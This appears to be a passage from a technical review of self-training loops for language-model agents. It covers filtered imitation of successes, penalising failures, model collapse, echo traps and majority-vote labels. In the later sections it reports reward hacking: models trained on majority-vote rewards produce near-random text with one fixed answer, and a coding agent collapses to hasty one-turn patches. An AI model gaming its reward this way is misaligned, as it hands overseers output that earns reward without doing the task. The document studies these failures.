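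To find the useful actions in failed episodes from the teacher, GPT-4, Lan and colleagues restarted the student from several points along each one. If the student succeeded from one of these points, they trained on the teacher's actions up to there together with the student's successful ending. If it succeeded from one point but failed from the next, they concluded that the teacher had made a mistake in between, and looked for a successful recovery to train on. The method reached 58.4% on the larger WebShop set, compared with 53.6% for ordinary filtered training with six attempts per task in each round. It requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated shop but not always in a deployed system.

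Lv, E and colleagues (2026), in *FailForge*, measured how many software engineering tasks are lost when a filter discards failed episodes. Their teacher, Kimi-K2.6, made five attempts at each of 2,401 tasks and failed every attempt on 832 of them, or 35%. For each of these tasks, an agent examined the failed runs and the correct patch, then wrote general advice on how to investigate such problems. A separate model checked that the advice didn't reveal the patch. The teacher then tried again with the advice in its context and solved more than a quarter of the tasks. Lv and colleagues removed the advice from the successful episodes before training a student model on them.

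A student with 4 billion parameters solved 59.6% of SWE-bench Verified after ordinary filtered training and 66.2% with the recovered episodes added. Giving the teacher five extra attempts at each unsolved task, without advice, raised the student's result to 63.0%, so about half of the improvement came from trying the hard tasks more often. The teacher solved more of the tasks with hints about the specific bug than with general advice, but the student trained on those episodes scored lower, at 63.8%. Getting the teacher to succeed on a hard task isn't enough if its success depends on information the student won't have.

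### Copying only an agent's own successes

Lauffer and colleagues found that filtering can lower an agent's success rate in practice, although in theory exact filtering can't lower it on the training tasks. They ran their 32-billion-parameter student three times on each training task, removed the failed runs and those with loops, and trained the student on the rest. Its performance on SWE-bench Verified fell sharply. The 7-billion-parameter student's performance changed little, but its training data also included 1,000 teacher episodes to keep it stable.

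Copying the student's steps also removed almost all the benefit of the mixed episodes for the larger student. When Lauffer and colleagues trained it on its own steps as well as the teacher's, it scored 31.8%, compared with 40.0% when trained on the teacher's steps alone and 31.2% originally. The smaller student scored 17% either way.

Lauffer and colleagues don't identify the cause. The larger student had already trained on 2,000 successful episodes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it may have had little left to learn from its own successes. That could explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. Sampling noise, overfitting, or a difference between the training tasks and the benchmark could explain a decline, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

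Adding more successes from the same tasks can also stop helping. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and trained the model on the correct ones. The model scored 30.0% on the AIME 2025 competition before training, 35.3% after training on 8,000 correct solutions, and 30.0% after training on 10,000. Chen and colleagues call this *scaling collapse* and attribute it to a lack of examples of recovering from mistakes.

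To create such examples, they cut each failed solution in half and had the same model write five new endings for each. They trained only on the endings that reached the right answer, with the first half in the history. This works like masking, except that a successful ending replaces the failed one. The first half may not contain a mistake, since the model may have gone wrong later.

With 10,000 of these recovery examples, the model scored 43.3%, but that set included harder examples that Chen and colleagues made by repeating the procedure on failed recovery attempts. Without the harder examples, the score fell from 40.0% with 8,000 recovery examples to 33.3% with 10,000, a larger drop than the one from 35.3% to 30.0% with ordinary successes. The drop with ordinary successes therefore isn't good evidence that success-only data is the problem. It is also a difference of less than two problems,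 since AIME 2025 has only 30.

Copying successes can also make an agent's behavior less varied before it has learned to explore. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* added self-imitation to reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-32B, which could run code while solving mathematics problems. The agent had few successes to replay early in training, and training on them repeatedly made its entropy collapse. It settled into its existing style of reasoning before learning to use the code tool well.

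The paper's remedy, SPEAR, makes four changes:

- The weight on replayed successes starts low and rises during training, which gives the agent time to try other approaches.
- SPEAR compares the reward of each stored episode with the median of recent average rewards, and drops the episode if it no longer does better.
- SPEAR leaves some tokens out of the update when the model is already confident in them and they have a high advantage.
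- A small reward for using tools encourages exploration at first, then fades so that the agent doesn't call tools just to collect it.

The results depend on the task and the model. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent scored 72.8% with GRPO alone, 77.3% with SPEAR's version of self-imitation added, and 88.9% with both self-imitation and the tool reward. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the scores were 77.6%, 90.6% and 85.2%, so adding the tool reward to self-imitation lowered the score. In all these runs, the agent also learned from new episodes through GRPO, which makes the actions in failed episodes less likely. The gains therefore don't show that copying successes would be enough by itself.

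### Pushing failures down

Copying successes and pushing down failures are the same on average when the samples are fresh. In the earlier example, copying the coding agent's successes gives an average push of +0.084 towards investigating. Ignoring the successes and giving each failure a weight of −1 produces the same push:

−0.06 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.3 = +0.084

But copying successes and penalizing failures affect the variety of solutions differently in a finite batch. Suppose a bug has two correct fixes. The agent tries the common one with probability 0.40, the rare one with probability 0.05, and a wrong fix the rest of the time. Copying a sample of the common fix lowers the rare fix's score by 0.05. Penalizing a sample of the wrong fix raises the rare fix's score by 0.05 and the common fix's score by 0.40. Copying successes can therefore suppress a correct solution that doesn't appear in the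 batch.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on their own answers to mathematics problems. Training on successes alone improved pass@1 but reduced pass@k for large k. Training on failures alone also improved pass@1, but without reducing pass@k for large k, up to 256. It often matched or outperformed standard reinforcement learning that used both successes and failures. The models wrote single answers, so the result may not carry over to agents with long episodes.

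In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of failures by training a tool-using agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its own attempts at mathematics problems. The agent was allowed to use Python. Each batch contained one attempt at each of 128 problems, with the batch's average reward as the baseline. After 700 updates, the agent averaged 36.2% on three mathematics benchmarks and called Python 3.3 times per attempt. When failures were left out of the update, the agent averaged 9.8% and stopped calling Python.

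The loss of tool use can't fully explain the result. In another run, the same model also stopped calling Python under GRPO, which trains it to make failed episodes less likely, yet it averaged 30.3% after 600 updates. Whatever the cause, training repeatedly on new successes alone was much worse here than training on both successes and failures.

A single round of training on successes can still be a good start. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved only about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it formatted commands badly. The model attempted each training task ten times, and the researchers fine-tuned it for one pass on its 6,548 successes, masking the turns that had caused formatting errors. The success rate rose to about 20%, probably in large part because the model now formatted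 its commands correctly.

Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate from 20% to 39%. The two methods can't be compared directly, because reinforcement learning started from the model that the filtered training had produced. It also kept collecting new episodes as the agent improved, whereas the filtered training used a single batch. The experiment shows that an agent can learn much more after one round of copying its successes, but not whether more rounds of filtering would have achieved the same.

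### Penalising the useful steps of a failed episode

A negative weight on a whole failed episode also penalises its useful steps. If a batch has only one attempt per task, it contains no successful attempt at the same task to offset that penalty.

Lan and colleagues tested ETO, a method that first trains the agent to copy a teacher's successful episodes, then to prefer them to its own failed attempts at the same tasks. ETO scored 42.0% on the larger WebShop set, compared with 46.4% for copying alone. It also did worse than copying alone on the smaller WebShop set and on ScienceWorld. ETO may have discouraged useful actions because it treats every action in a failed attempt as bad, but the comparison doesn't isolate this as the cause.

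Hu and colleagues tried limiting the penalty to the tokens most likely to have caused the failure. They ranked the tokens in each failed episode by the model's entropy, assuming that mistakes tend to occur where the model is uncertain. In a different model's failed terminal tasks, 72% of the passages marked as causing the failure were among the top fifth of tokens by entropy, compared with an expected 20% for random passages of the same length.

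They then trained the Python-using agent by penalizing only the highest-entropy share of tokens in each failed episode, while training on every token in the successful ones.

| Share of tokens penalised in failed episodes | Best average accuracy | Python calls per attempt late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0% | 3.30 |
| 90% | 39.4% | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.2% | 0.03 |
| None | 13.1% | 0.00 |

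Not penalising the most confident tenth of the tokens helped slightly, but penalising only the least confident fifth hurt, even though most of the marked mistakes had been in that range. One reason may be that this also weakened the overall penalty. Hu and colleagues didn't increase the weight on the remaining tokens, so the total penalty fell by about 80%, which brought training closer to copying successes alone. Restoring it would show whether the choice of tokens matters.

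The benefit of the 90% setting is also uncertain. The accuracies are the highest that each run reached, which favours runs with large fluctuations. On mathematics problems without tools, a smaller model's best average was 37.9% with the 90% setting and 37.1% with the full penalty. By the last test, the two averages were almost equal.

Failed episodes can also dominate the update if they are longer than successful ones. Suppose half the episodes in a batch succeed, with a weight of +0.5 each, and half fail, with a weight of −0.5 each, but the failures are three times as long. If every step counts equally, the average weight is −0.25, so the batch mostly pushes the agent away from the actions it took.

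Hu and colleagues found that this can make training unstable. They continued training the same partly trained agent in two separate runs, one counting every token equally and the other counting every episode equally. After about 150 updates, the average response in the first run had grown from 2,573 tokens to 3,947, and 45% of responses hit the length limit. In the second run, the average was 2,518 tokens and 17% hit the limit.

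Dividing by episode length biases copying towards short episodes, but it can keep training stable when some weights are negative and the whole batch shares one baseline. This matters less for GRPO when attempts at the same task have similar lengths, because GRPO computes its baseline from those attempts and the positive and negative weights nearly balance within each task.

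## Experiments with repeated rounds of self-training

When a model produces its own training data round after round, a small change in one round carries over into the next. The model's outputs may become less varied while its success rate holds steady, or the success rate may fall too, sometimes after rising at first. A developer who tests only the final model can't tell whether the success rate fell steadily or rose first.

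### Copying without a reward

The best-known warning about such loops is *model collapse*. As Mitchell recounts in *No Model Required* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained repeatedly on generated data loses the rare parts of the original distribution, so its output varies less with each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this collapse depends on discarding the old data. They proved that the error stays bounded if each generation trains on all the earlier data, real and synthetic, and their experimental results were consistent with this.

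The coding agent that refits its policy to ten of its own choices shows why keeping the data helps. If each round replaces the old choices, the expected value of p(1 − p) shrinks by a tenth every round and eventually reaches zero. If the agent refits to every choice it has ever made, the newest ten are only half of the data in round two and a third in round three. In round k, p(1 − p) then shrinks by a factor of

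1 − 1/(10k²)

The product of these factors never falls below 0.84, so p(1 − p), which starts at 0.21, levels off at about 0.18. The agent keeps most of its variety but doesn't improve, because the average of p is still 0.3.

Mitchell tested a loop that keeps no old data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 long documents at temperature 1.0, two on each of 40 topics. Mitchell fine-tuned the model on 40 of the documents for three passes, had the new model write the next 80, and repeated this for six rounds. In one chain, Mitchell chose the 40 documents at random. This is close to unfiltered self-imitation, except that Mitchell cut off each training document where it began to repeat four-word phrases.

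The model still began to repeat itself. By the sixth round, an essay about kindness from strangers ended with two nearly identical paragraphs that alternated until the document reached its length limit.

### Selecting documents by entropy rate

Two further chains tested whether a better choice of documents would slow the decline. One kept the documents with the highest *entropy rate*, which Mitchell estimated from the text alone. For each word i, the method finds Λᵢ, the length of the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't already appeared in the document. For a document of n words, the estimate in bits per word is

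Ĥ = n log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ

Repetitive text has long matching phrases, so its estimate is low. Mitchell scored the first 1,500 words of each document. At that length, 0.79 bits per word corresponds to an average phrase of about 13 words, and 1.43 bits per word to about 7 words.

The other chain kept the documents in which the model had been least certain of its next token. This needs access to the model's probabilities. The results after six rounds, with the last three columns relative to random choice, were as follows:

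| Documents kept for training | Entropy rate (bits per word) | Distinct three-word phrases | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Least certain half | 1.16 | +7% | +4% | −3% |
| Highest entropy rate | 1.43 | +42% | +30% | −19% |

The changes of 7%, 4% and 3% were not statistically significant. Choosing documents by uncertainty stopped working almost at once, because after one round of training the model was about equally certain of every document. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13.

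The entropy filter slowed the collapse but didn't stop it. The documents it picked from the original model's 80 averaged 3.98 bits per word, so all 80 must have averaged at least 1.99, well above the 1.43 that remained after six rounds. Documents also became slightly more similar to one another under the filter than under random choice, even though each was more varied internally.

Mitchell's significance tests treat the 80 documents from each final model as separate data points, but all 80 come from a single chain of training, so the tests don't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the chain. A second experiment, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, gave the same ordering, with 2.91 bits per word for the entropy filter and 2.12 for random choice.

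Accuracy changed differently from variety. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, the score dropped from 72.9% to about 67% after one round and to about 65% after six, whichever documents Mitchell kept. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. Repetition can't explain most of the HellaSwag loss, which came in the first round. That loss looks more like the damage Thinking Machines saw in its chat model from a single batch.

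Forty documents is also a very small sample, and a model trained on it for three passes fits it closely. Under the theory of drift, variety should therefore fall much faster here than for an agent that trains on thousands of episodes a round.

### Rounds of copying only correct answers

Accuracy usually rises at first when the reward is true. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human-written solutions, then had each one repeatedly generate 50 answers per problem and train on those that matched the known answer. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B improved from 41.6% to 53.9% in five rounds, and Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% to a peak of 68.9%. Across the tests, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

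Other abilities declined while these scores rose, a pattern Wu and colleagues call *self-improvement reversal*. Mistral's answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. After training on GSM8K, the model also did worse on algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset.

Wu and colleagues then gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each test problem that it had missed and a later model had solved. The first model solved nearly all of them, so repeated training had mostly taught the model to give, on its first attempt, answers it could already produce. The evidence is weaker on their commonsense test because its questions are multiple-choice, and 64 attempts will often include a lucky guess.

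Some of the lost variety may come from the sampling settings. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.75, which favours common answers even before any filtering. For the coding agent, this temperature would lower the share of investigations in the samples from 30% to 24%, and the effect would recur every round.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, later found the same trade-off between first attempts and many attempts. Qwen3-4B wrote short text-editing programs from examples and was then trained on those that an exact checker approved. On tasks of the training difficulty, pass@8 rose by 6.4 points in the first round and 2.3 in the second. On a harder set, it rose by 3.2 and then 3.9. In all four repetitions of the training, the trained model solved more tasks than the original with eight attempts but fewer with 64.

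Strozzi didn't see the collapse in variety that Wu and colleagues reported. The number of different correct programs in the training data grew over the rounds, although this count doesn't measure how varied the text is. The loop also ran for only a few rounds.

Training with a true reward doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Strozzi cites ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run by Liu and colleagues that raised pass@k across the whole range of k and solved problems the original model never solved. Unlike a few rounds of copying successes, ProRL used reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on varied tasks, with a penalty to limit how far the policy moved. Any of these differences could explain the result.

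### A coding model that rose and then fell

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B with REINFORCE on competitive programming problems, using a grader that only passes or fails a program. In a single 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end.

This version of REINFORCE had no baseline and didn't centre the rewards. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, which Lin implies but doesn't state, the method amounts to filtered self-imitation with fresh samples at every step. Imitating failures therefore can't cause a fall. Lin sampled at temperature 0.7 without correcting for it, so a push towards common answers may have contributed to a fall.

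Lin also ran longer experiments as chains of ten 20-step campaigns, each starting from the model the previous one produced. In a comparison with GRPO, which gives failures a negative weight, Lin kept almost everything else the same. The table shows average pass@1 at the end of a chain, with 95% intervals in brackets where Lin reports them.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
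|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% (2.1–9.5) | 11.8% (5.2–18.3) |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% (14.1–28.0), three seeds |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% (15.7–25.1) |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% (0.0–28.1), three seeds |

Training on the failures helped the 7-billion-parameter model by about nine points but made little difference to the smaller one. Hu and colleagues found that their mathematics agent also did much better when it learned from its failures.

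GRPO didn't make individual campaigns more stable. With REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter model fell by an average of 17.6 points between its highest and last readings in a campaign, compared with 16.5 points with GRPO. Lin concludes that GRPO carries more of each campaign's learning over to the next but barely changes the fall within a campaign.

### How much of the fall could be noise

Lin's readings are too noisy to establish that the pass rate fell within each campaign. Each reading is the share of 16 programs that pass on one randomly chosen problem. If training changed nothing and the model solved every problem 25% of the time, the highest of 20 such readings would still exceed the last by about 21 percentage points on average, more than the gap Lin found. Lin averages some curves over five steps, which would reduce the gap expected by chance, but differences in difficulty between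 problems would increase it.

The sudden drops have the same problem. On average, 78% of the fall from peak to end happened in one step, which Lin describes as a cliff. Measurements with independent noise would also jump up and down like this, even if the model never changed suddenly.

There is also reason to doubt the size of the rise and fall in the 200-step run. Lin restarted training from three of its checkpoints for 20 steps each:

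| Restarted from | First reading | Last reading | Average over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50, at the peak | 63% | 81% | 27% |
| Step 100 | 31% | 77% | 31% |
| Step 150, after the fall | 41% | 0% | 24% |

Lin contrasts the last readings of 81% and 0% and concludes that the model from step 150 could not recover. But the averages for the peak and the supposedly collapsed model differ by only three points, and all three averages are close to the 25% at which the run began. The original run may still have collapsed between steps 150 and 200, but the 81% peak probably reflects one easy problem more than the model's ability.

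Separate tests of finished models gave conflicting results about the effect of REINFORCE. On one held-out set of Python problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.3% after five REINFORCE campaigns, about half the untrained model's 25.0%. On another set, the five-campaign models scored 41.5%, which suggests that REINFORCE may have improved the success rate. A larger, untrained model scored 37.7% on the first set and 34.2% on the second, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the conflict.

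### The echo trap in agents

Better evidence of a rise and fall comes from agents that act over several turns. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with PPO and GRPO and tested them on 256 fixed tasks per environment, which avoids the noise of testing on a single random problem.

One of the simplest environments is a choice between two arms of a slot machine, called Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it pays more than Phoenix on average but usually less on a single try. Early in training, the model gave varied reasons for its choice. By step 150, it chose Dragon in almost identical phrases and gave no reason.

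Wang and colleagues call this an *echo trap*. Phrases that earn a reward become more common, so they fill more of the next batch and are reinforced again. Dragon is the right choice, so the loss of variety didn't lower the average reward at first. But the reward eventually collapsed too, as it did in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. On WebShop, where a larger model began with high rewards, training didn't collapse with either algorithm.

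PPO and GRPO both make failed attempts less likely, so an agent can fall into the trap even when it isn't trained to copy its failures. A narrowing spread of rewards was an early warning. With PPO on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, the differences in reward between attempts at the same task shrank sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90.

GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt at it earns the same reward, so Wang and colleagues ranked tasks by the standard deviation of their rewards and trained only on the highest-ranked ones. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented collapse during the run. The filtering helped GRPO less.

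This filter selects tasks and keeps both the successful and the failed attempts at them. A success filter would instead keep every success, even on easy tasks the agent no longer needs to practice, and discard the failures on difficult tasks, which provide a contrast with the successes.

### Reasoning that varies but ignores the task

Entropy can miss a similar failure. In *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained mainly Qwen2.5-3B in a wider range of environments. They found that some agents' reasoning still varied between attempts at the same task but no longer depended on the task. A coding agent with this problem might respond to every bug with some variation of "I should inspect the relevant file and make a careful change".

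They call this *template collapse* and separate it from ordinary loss of variety with the identity

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the task with its history so far, and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety of reasoning within a task, which entropy monitoring measures. The *mutual information* I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the task, and it can fall to zero while H(Z | X) stays high.

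To estimate how much the reasoning depended on the task, the team checked which prompt in a batch made each piece of reasoning most probable under the model. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores the task would match its own prompt only 1.6% of the time. Measures of this kind fell before the success rate did. Across runs, the best version had a moderate correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A developer watching only entropy would have had no useful warning.

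Their explanation again starts with equal rewards, which give no direction for updating the policy. Other terms in the loss still change it, commonly an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from an older policy. These terms don't depend on whether the reasoning fits the task, so over many updates they can reduce the differences in reasoning between tasks.

Filtering tasks by reward variance raised PPO's best success rate, averaged over four tasks, from 67.6% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, which improved from 12.9% to 28.9%, while a numbers game already at 97.9% didn't change. The average improved for every algorithm and model tested, though some individual tasks got worse. On Frozen Lake, filtering no longer helped when the ice was very slippery, because differences in reward mostly reflected luck.

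### Signs of the trap in larger tasks

*EvoTrainer* (2026) reports an echo trap in a 4-billion-parameter software engineering agent whose episodes had become too long. One attempted fix multiplied the reward for correctness by an efficiency factor. The agent used fewer turns at first, then collapsed to nearly trivial one-turn episodes. A version without the factor, which gave partial credit for correctness, stayed usable for hundreds of steps.

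When rewards include partial credit and shrink with the number of turns, an agent can earn more for a hasty patch than for a full repair. Suppose a full repair earns full credit of 1, but taking 60 turns reduces its reward to 0.3, while a hasty one-turn patch earns partial credit of 0.4 with no reduction. Once all the agent's attempts are hasty patches with about the same reward, training has no better attempts to reinforce.

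Splitting episodes into several training examples can also cause problems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, and training collapsed quickly when one episode supplied several examples. These examples shared long stretches of history, so each batch was much less varied than its size suggested. Using one turn from each episode fixed the problem. A coding team that splits a 50-step repair into 50 training examples could have a similar problem.

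### Stopping early

Lin's early-stopping rule set the length of each new campaign to three steps more than the previous campaign had taken to reach its highest reading, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. Each new campaign started from the previous one's best checkpoint. With REINFORCE, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's final pass@1 from 11.8% to 22.2%, though the intervals overlap.

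The rule also cut computing time by almost half. If training was harming the model, less training would do less harm, even if the chosen checkpoint was no better than any other. The early-stopped chains didn't end above the untrained model's 25.0%, which supports this reading. Shorter campaigns of a fixed length would be a useful control.

Early stopping was also unreliable with GRPO. Two of the three chains ended 2.7 and 3.7 points higher than matching chains without it. The third scored 33–34% in its eighth and ninth campaigns and 0% in its tenth. That drop comes from a single reading and may be exaggerated, but three seeds are too few to show that combining early stopping with GRPO helps.

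After a campaign had finished, another rule returned the model to that campaign's best checkpoint and shortened the next campaign if the score had fallen badly. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 4.9% to 9.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points for the improvement. The larger model showed no clear gain.

### Fresh data and penalties for moving away

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues used a reward to train agents on Sokoban. They compared agents that collected a new batch of episodes before every update with agents that reused each batch for five or ten updates. The agents with fresh batches learned faster and did better on related tasks. In theory, reusing samples can help an agent find a rare good action, but that theory assumes exact gradients, which can't be computed from small batches.

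This doesn't conflict with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' advice to keep old data. Without a reward, old data prevents drift and there is no improvement for it to hold back. Training with a reward does produce improvement, which old data can hold back. A developer who wants to preserve variety could keep the original demonstrations and still replace the agent's own episodes often, but none of these agent experiments tested that mixture.

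Penalties for leaving the old policy did worse. The usual one is the *KL divergence*,

Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

which is zero when the policy π matches a reference policy π_ref and grows as they separate. Lin added it to REINFORCE over three campaigns of 50 steps. With a fixed penalty, the final readings were 7%, 10% and 8%. A penalty that increased over time gave 0%, 6% and 0%, and no penalty gave 6%, 75% and 22%. These are single noisy readings, so they don't show that the penalty was harmful, but they give no sign that it helped.

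Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model in each new campaign close to the damaged model from the previous one. That can't explain the result of the first campaign, which started from an undamaged model and ended just as low with the penalty as without it.

In the agent experiments, the KL penalty was not a cure for collapse. Removing it in *RAGEN* raised the best success rate and delayed the collapse. In *RAGEN-2*, changing its strength mostly affected how far the policy moved and did little to make the reasoning depend on the task. *ProRL* used KL control in a successful long run, but it also periodically reset the reference policy, so the penalty didn't permanently tie the model to its starting point.

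A fixed KL penalty might be more useful in a loop that trains the agent to copy all of its episodes. It would pull the policy back whenever sampling noise moved it, much as keeping the original data does. Lin and the two RAGEN teams all trained with rewards, so their results don't test this use.

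## Experiments in which the success label is wrong

A success filter removes only the failures that are labeled as failures. Developers without tests or known answers often label episodes using the model's own outputs, usually by treating its most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, the mistake is labeled a success, and training makes it more common. In experiments, training on these labels often helps at first, but it can severely damage the model's performance if it goes on too long.

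### A common mistake that wins the vote

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, always with the same answer, and correctly 40% of the time. The developer samples three answers and trains the model on the one that wins the vote. The wrong answer wins if it appears two or three times:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The wrong answer therefore makes up 64.8% of the training examples on average, although the model gives it only 60% of the time. Training on every answer would have kept that share at 60% on average, and a filter that used the true answer would have removed the wrong answer. If the developer repeatedly refits the model to a large number of such votes, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 60% to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over five rounds. By then the model gives the right answer so rarely that even correct labels would leave few examples to train on.

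Voting over more samples makes this worse. The wrong answer wins 71% of the time with eight samples and about 87% with 32. If the model had been right 60% of the time, the right answer would have won at these same rates. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

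The same thing happens when the vote serves as the reward in a policy gradient. A wrong answer agrees with the majority unless both of the other samples are right, so its average reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A right answer has an average reward of only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives the average push towards an answer with probability p, when there are two possible answers and three samples:

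F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is the difference between the two average rewards, here 0.2, and it favours whichever answer is more common. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the model comes to give the same answer almost every time, so the push fades. For the wrong answer in this example, F is 0.048.

### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, using majority votes as rewards. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and an answer earned 1 if it matched the majority and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained the same model using the true answers instead of the majority votes.

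At first, both versions improved at about the same rate on three sets of competition problems that they hadn't trained on. After training on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 older AIME problems, the best accuracy with votes was about as high as with true answers. But when both versions trained on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy with votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with true answers kept rising. The peak was about 75% of the final accuracy with true answers.

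The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model began writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guaranteed agreement. This is *reward hacking*, earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Agents can also collapse when their rewards are correct, but the comparison model trained on the same problems without collapsing, so the votes probably caused this collapse.

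A model that collapses in this way can still be able to solve the problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was asked how to prepare a sugar solution after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. It correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also solved a physics problem and answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all its attempts at each problem gave the same answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the performance of three Qwen models trained on MATH fell sharply under majority voting but stayed stable when the reward also used a rephrased version of each problem as a cross-check.

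Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse on DAPO. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a validation set with true answers for just 1% of the problems was enough to show when to stop. They also avoided the collapse by voting once with the original model and keeping those labels fixed. Fixed labels can still be wrong, but the model can't increase its reward by changing them. Training also stayed stable for three full passes when they used only the third of the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most often.

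### Problems that pull one another towards the same answer

In Ding's equation, the model's answers to each problem shift towards the most common answer to that problem, so the equation doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. Ding attributes this to the problems sharing parameters.

In a simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers. Each problem's score is the sum of a part specific to that problem and a part that all the problems share, such as a general preference for one answer. The score initially favors one answer on half the problems and the other answer on the rest, so the two halves' effects on the shared part cancel.

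Sampling noise then moves the shared part slightly in one direction, which shifts every problem the same way. The model becomes more confident on the problems where it already favored that direction, so those problems push the shared part harder while the others push it less, and the imbalance grows. This happens only while the probabilities are between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, greater confidence weakens the push and the imbalance shrinks.

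The model keeps its mixture of right and wrong answers if it settles on a separate answer for each problem before the shared preference takes over. Otherwise it collapses. With N problems, the part of the model specific to each problem receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared part receives all of it. Adding problems therefore slows the settling without slowing the growth of the shared preference, and collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems.

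In one set of simulations, the model started with 62% confidence in its preferred answers, which were right for 80% of the problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% when the number of problems was below a critical value of about 536, but above that it fell to 50% while the reward rose to 0.999.

This could explain why He and colleagues (2026), cited by Ding, found training of this kind stable with up to 128 problems but consistently saw reward hacking with 512 or more. It is also consistent with a test by Shafayat and colleagues, in which a model didn't lose accuracy when trained on its own votes for the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

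Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. The network never collapsed when its output was designed to cancel any shared preference, and it collapsed again when Ding added a shared preference back. But forecasts of collapse based on the initial network were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with almost no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

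An extra reward for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another rule unrelated to the task. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so these results show that the mechanism is possible but don't establish that it caused the collapse on DAPO.

### Wrong votes that cancel out

The calculation that gave 0.648 treats a question as if the model trained on it alone. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) show in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong vote has little effect on its own question when the batch is large and varied. A question's own examples accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. In the first batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of the questions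 they analysed, but the update still raised the expected chance of a correct answer on 82% of those 76.

Wrong labels change the direction of an update more when the errors follow a common pattern, because such errors add up across questions, while unrelated errors mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between updates computed with true and altered labels. The cosine is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels made the average update smaller but left the cosine at about 1. When they reversed labels according to the length of the answer, the cosine fell to 0.29 with 20% of labels wrong and to −0.13 with 31% wrong.

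The success labels for an agent in everyday use may well have systematic errors. If a developer counts a session as a success whenever the user stops replying, the label will be wrong for the same reason in many episodes, and more data won't average the error away.

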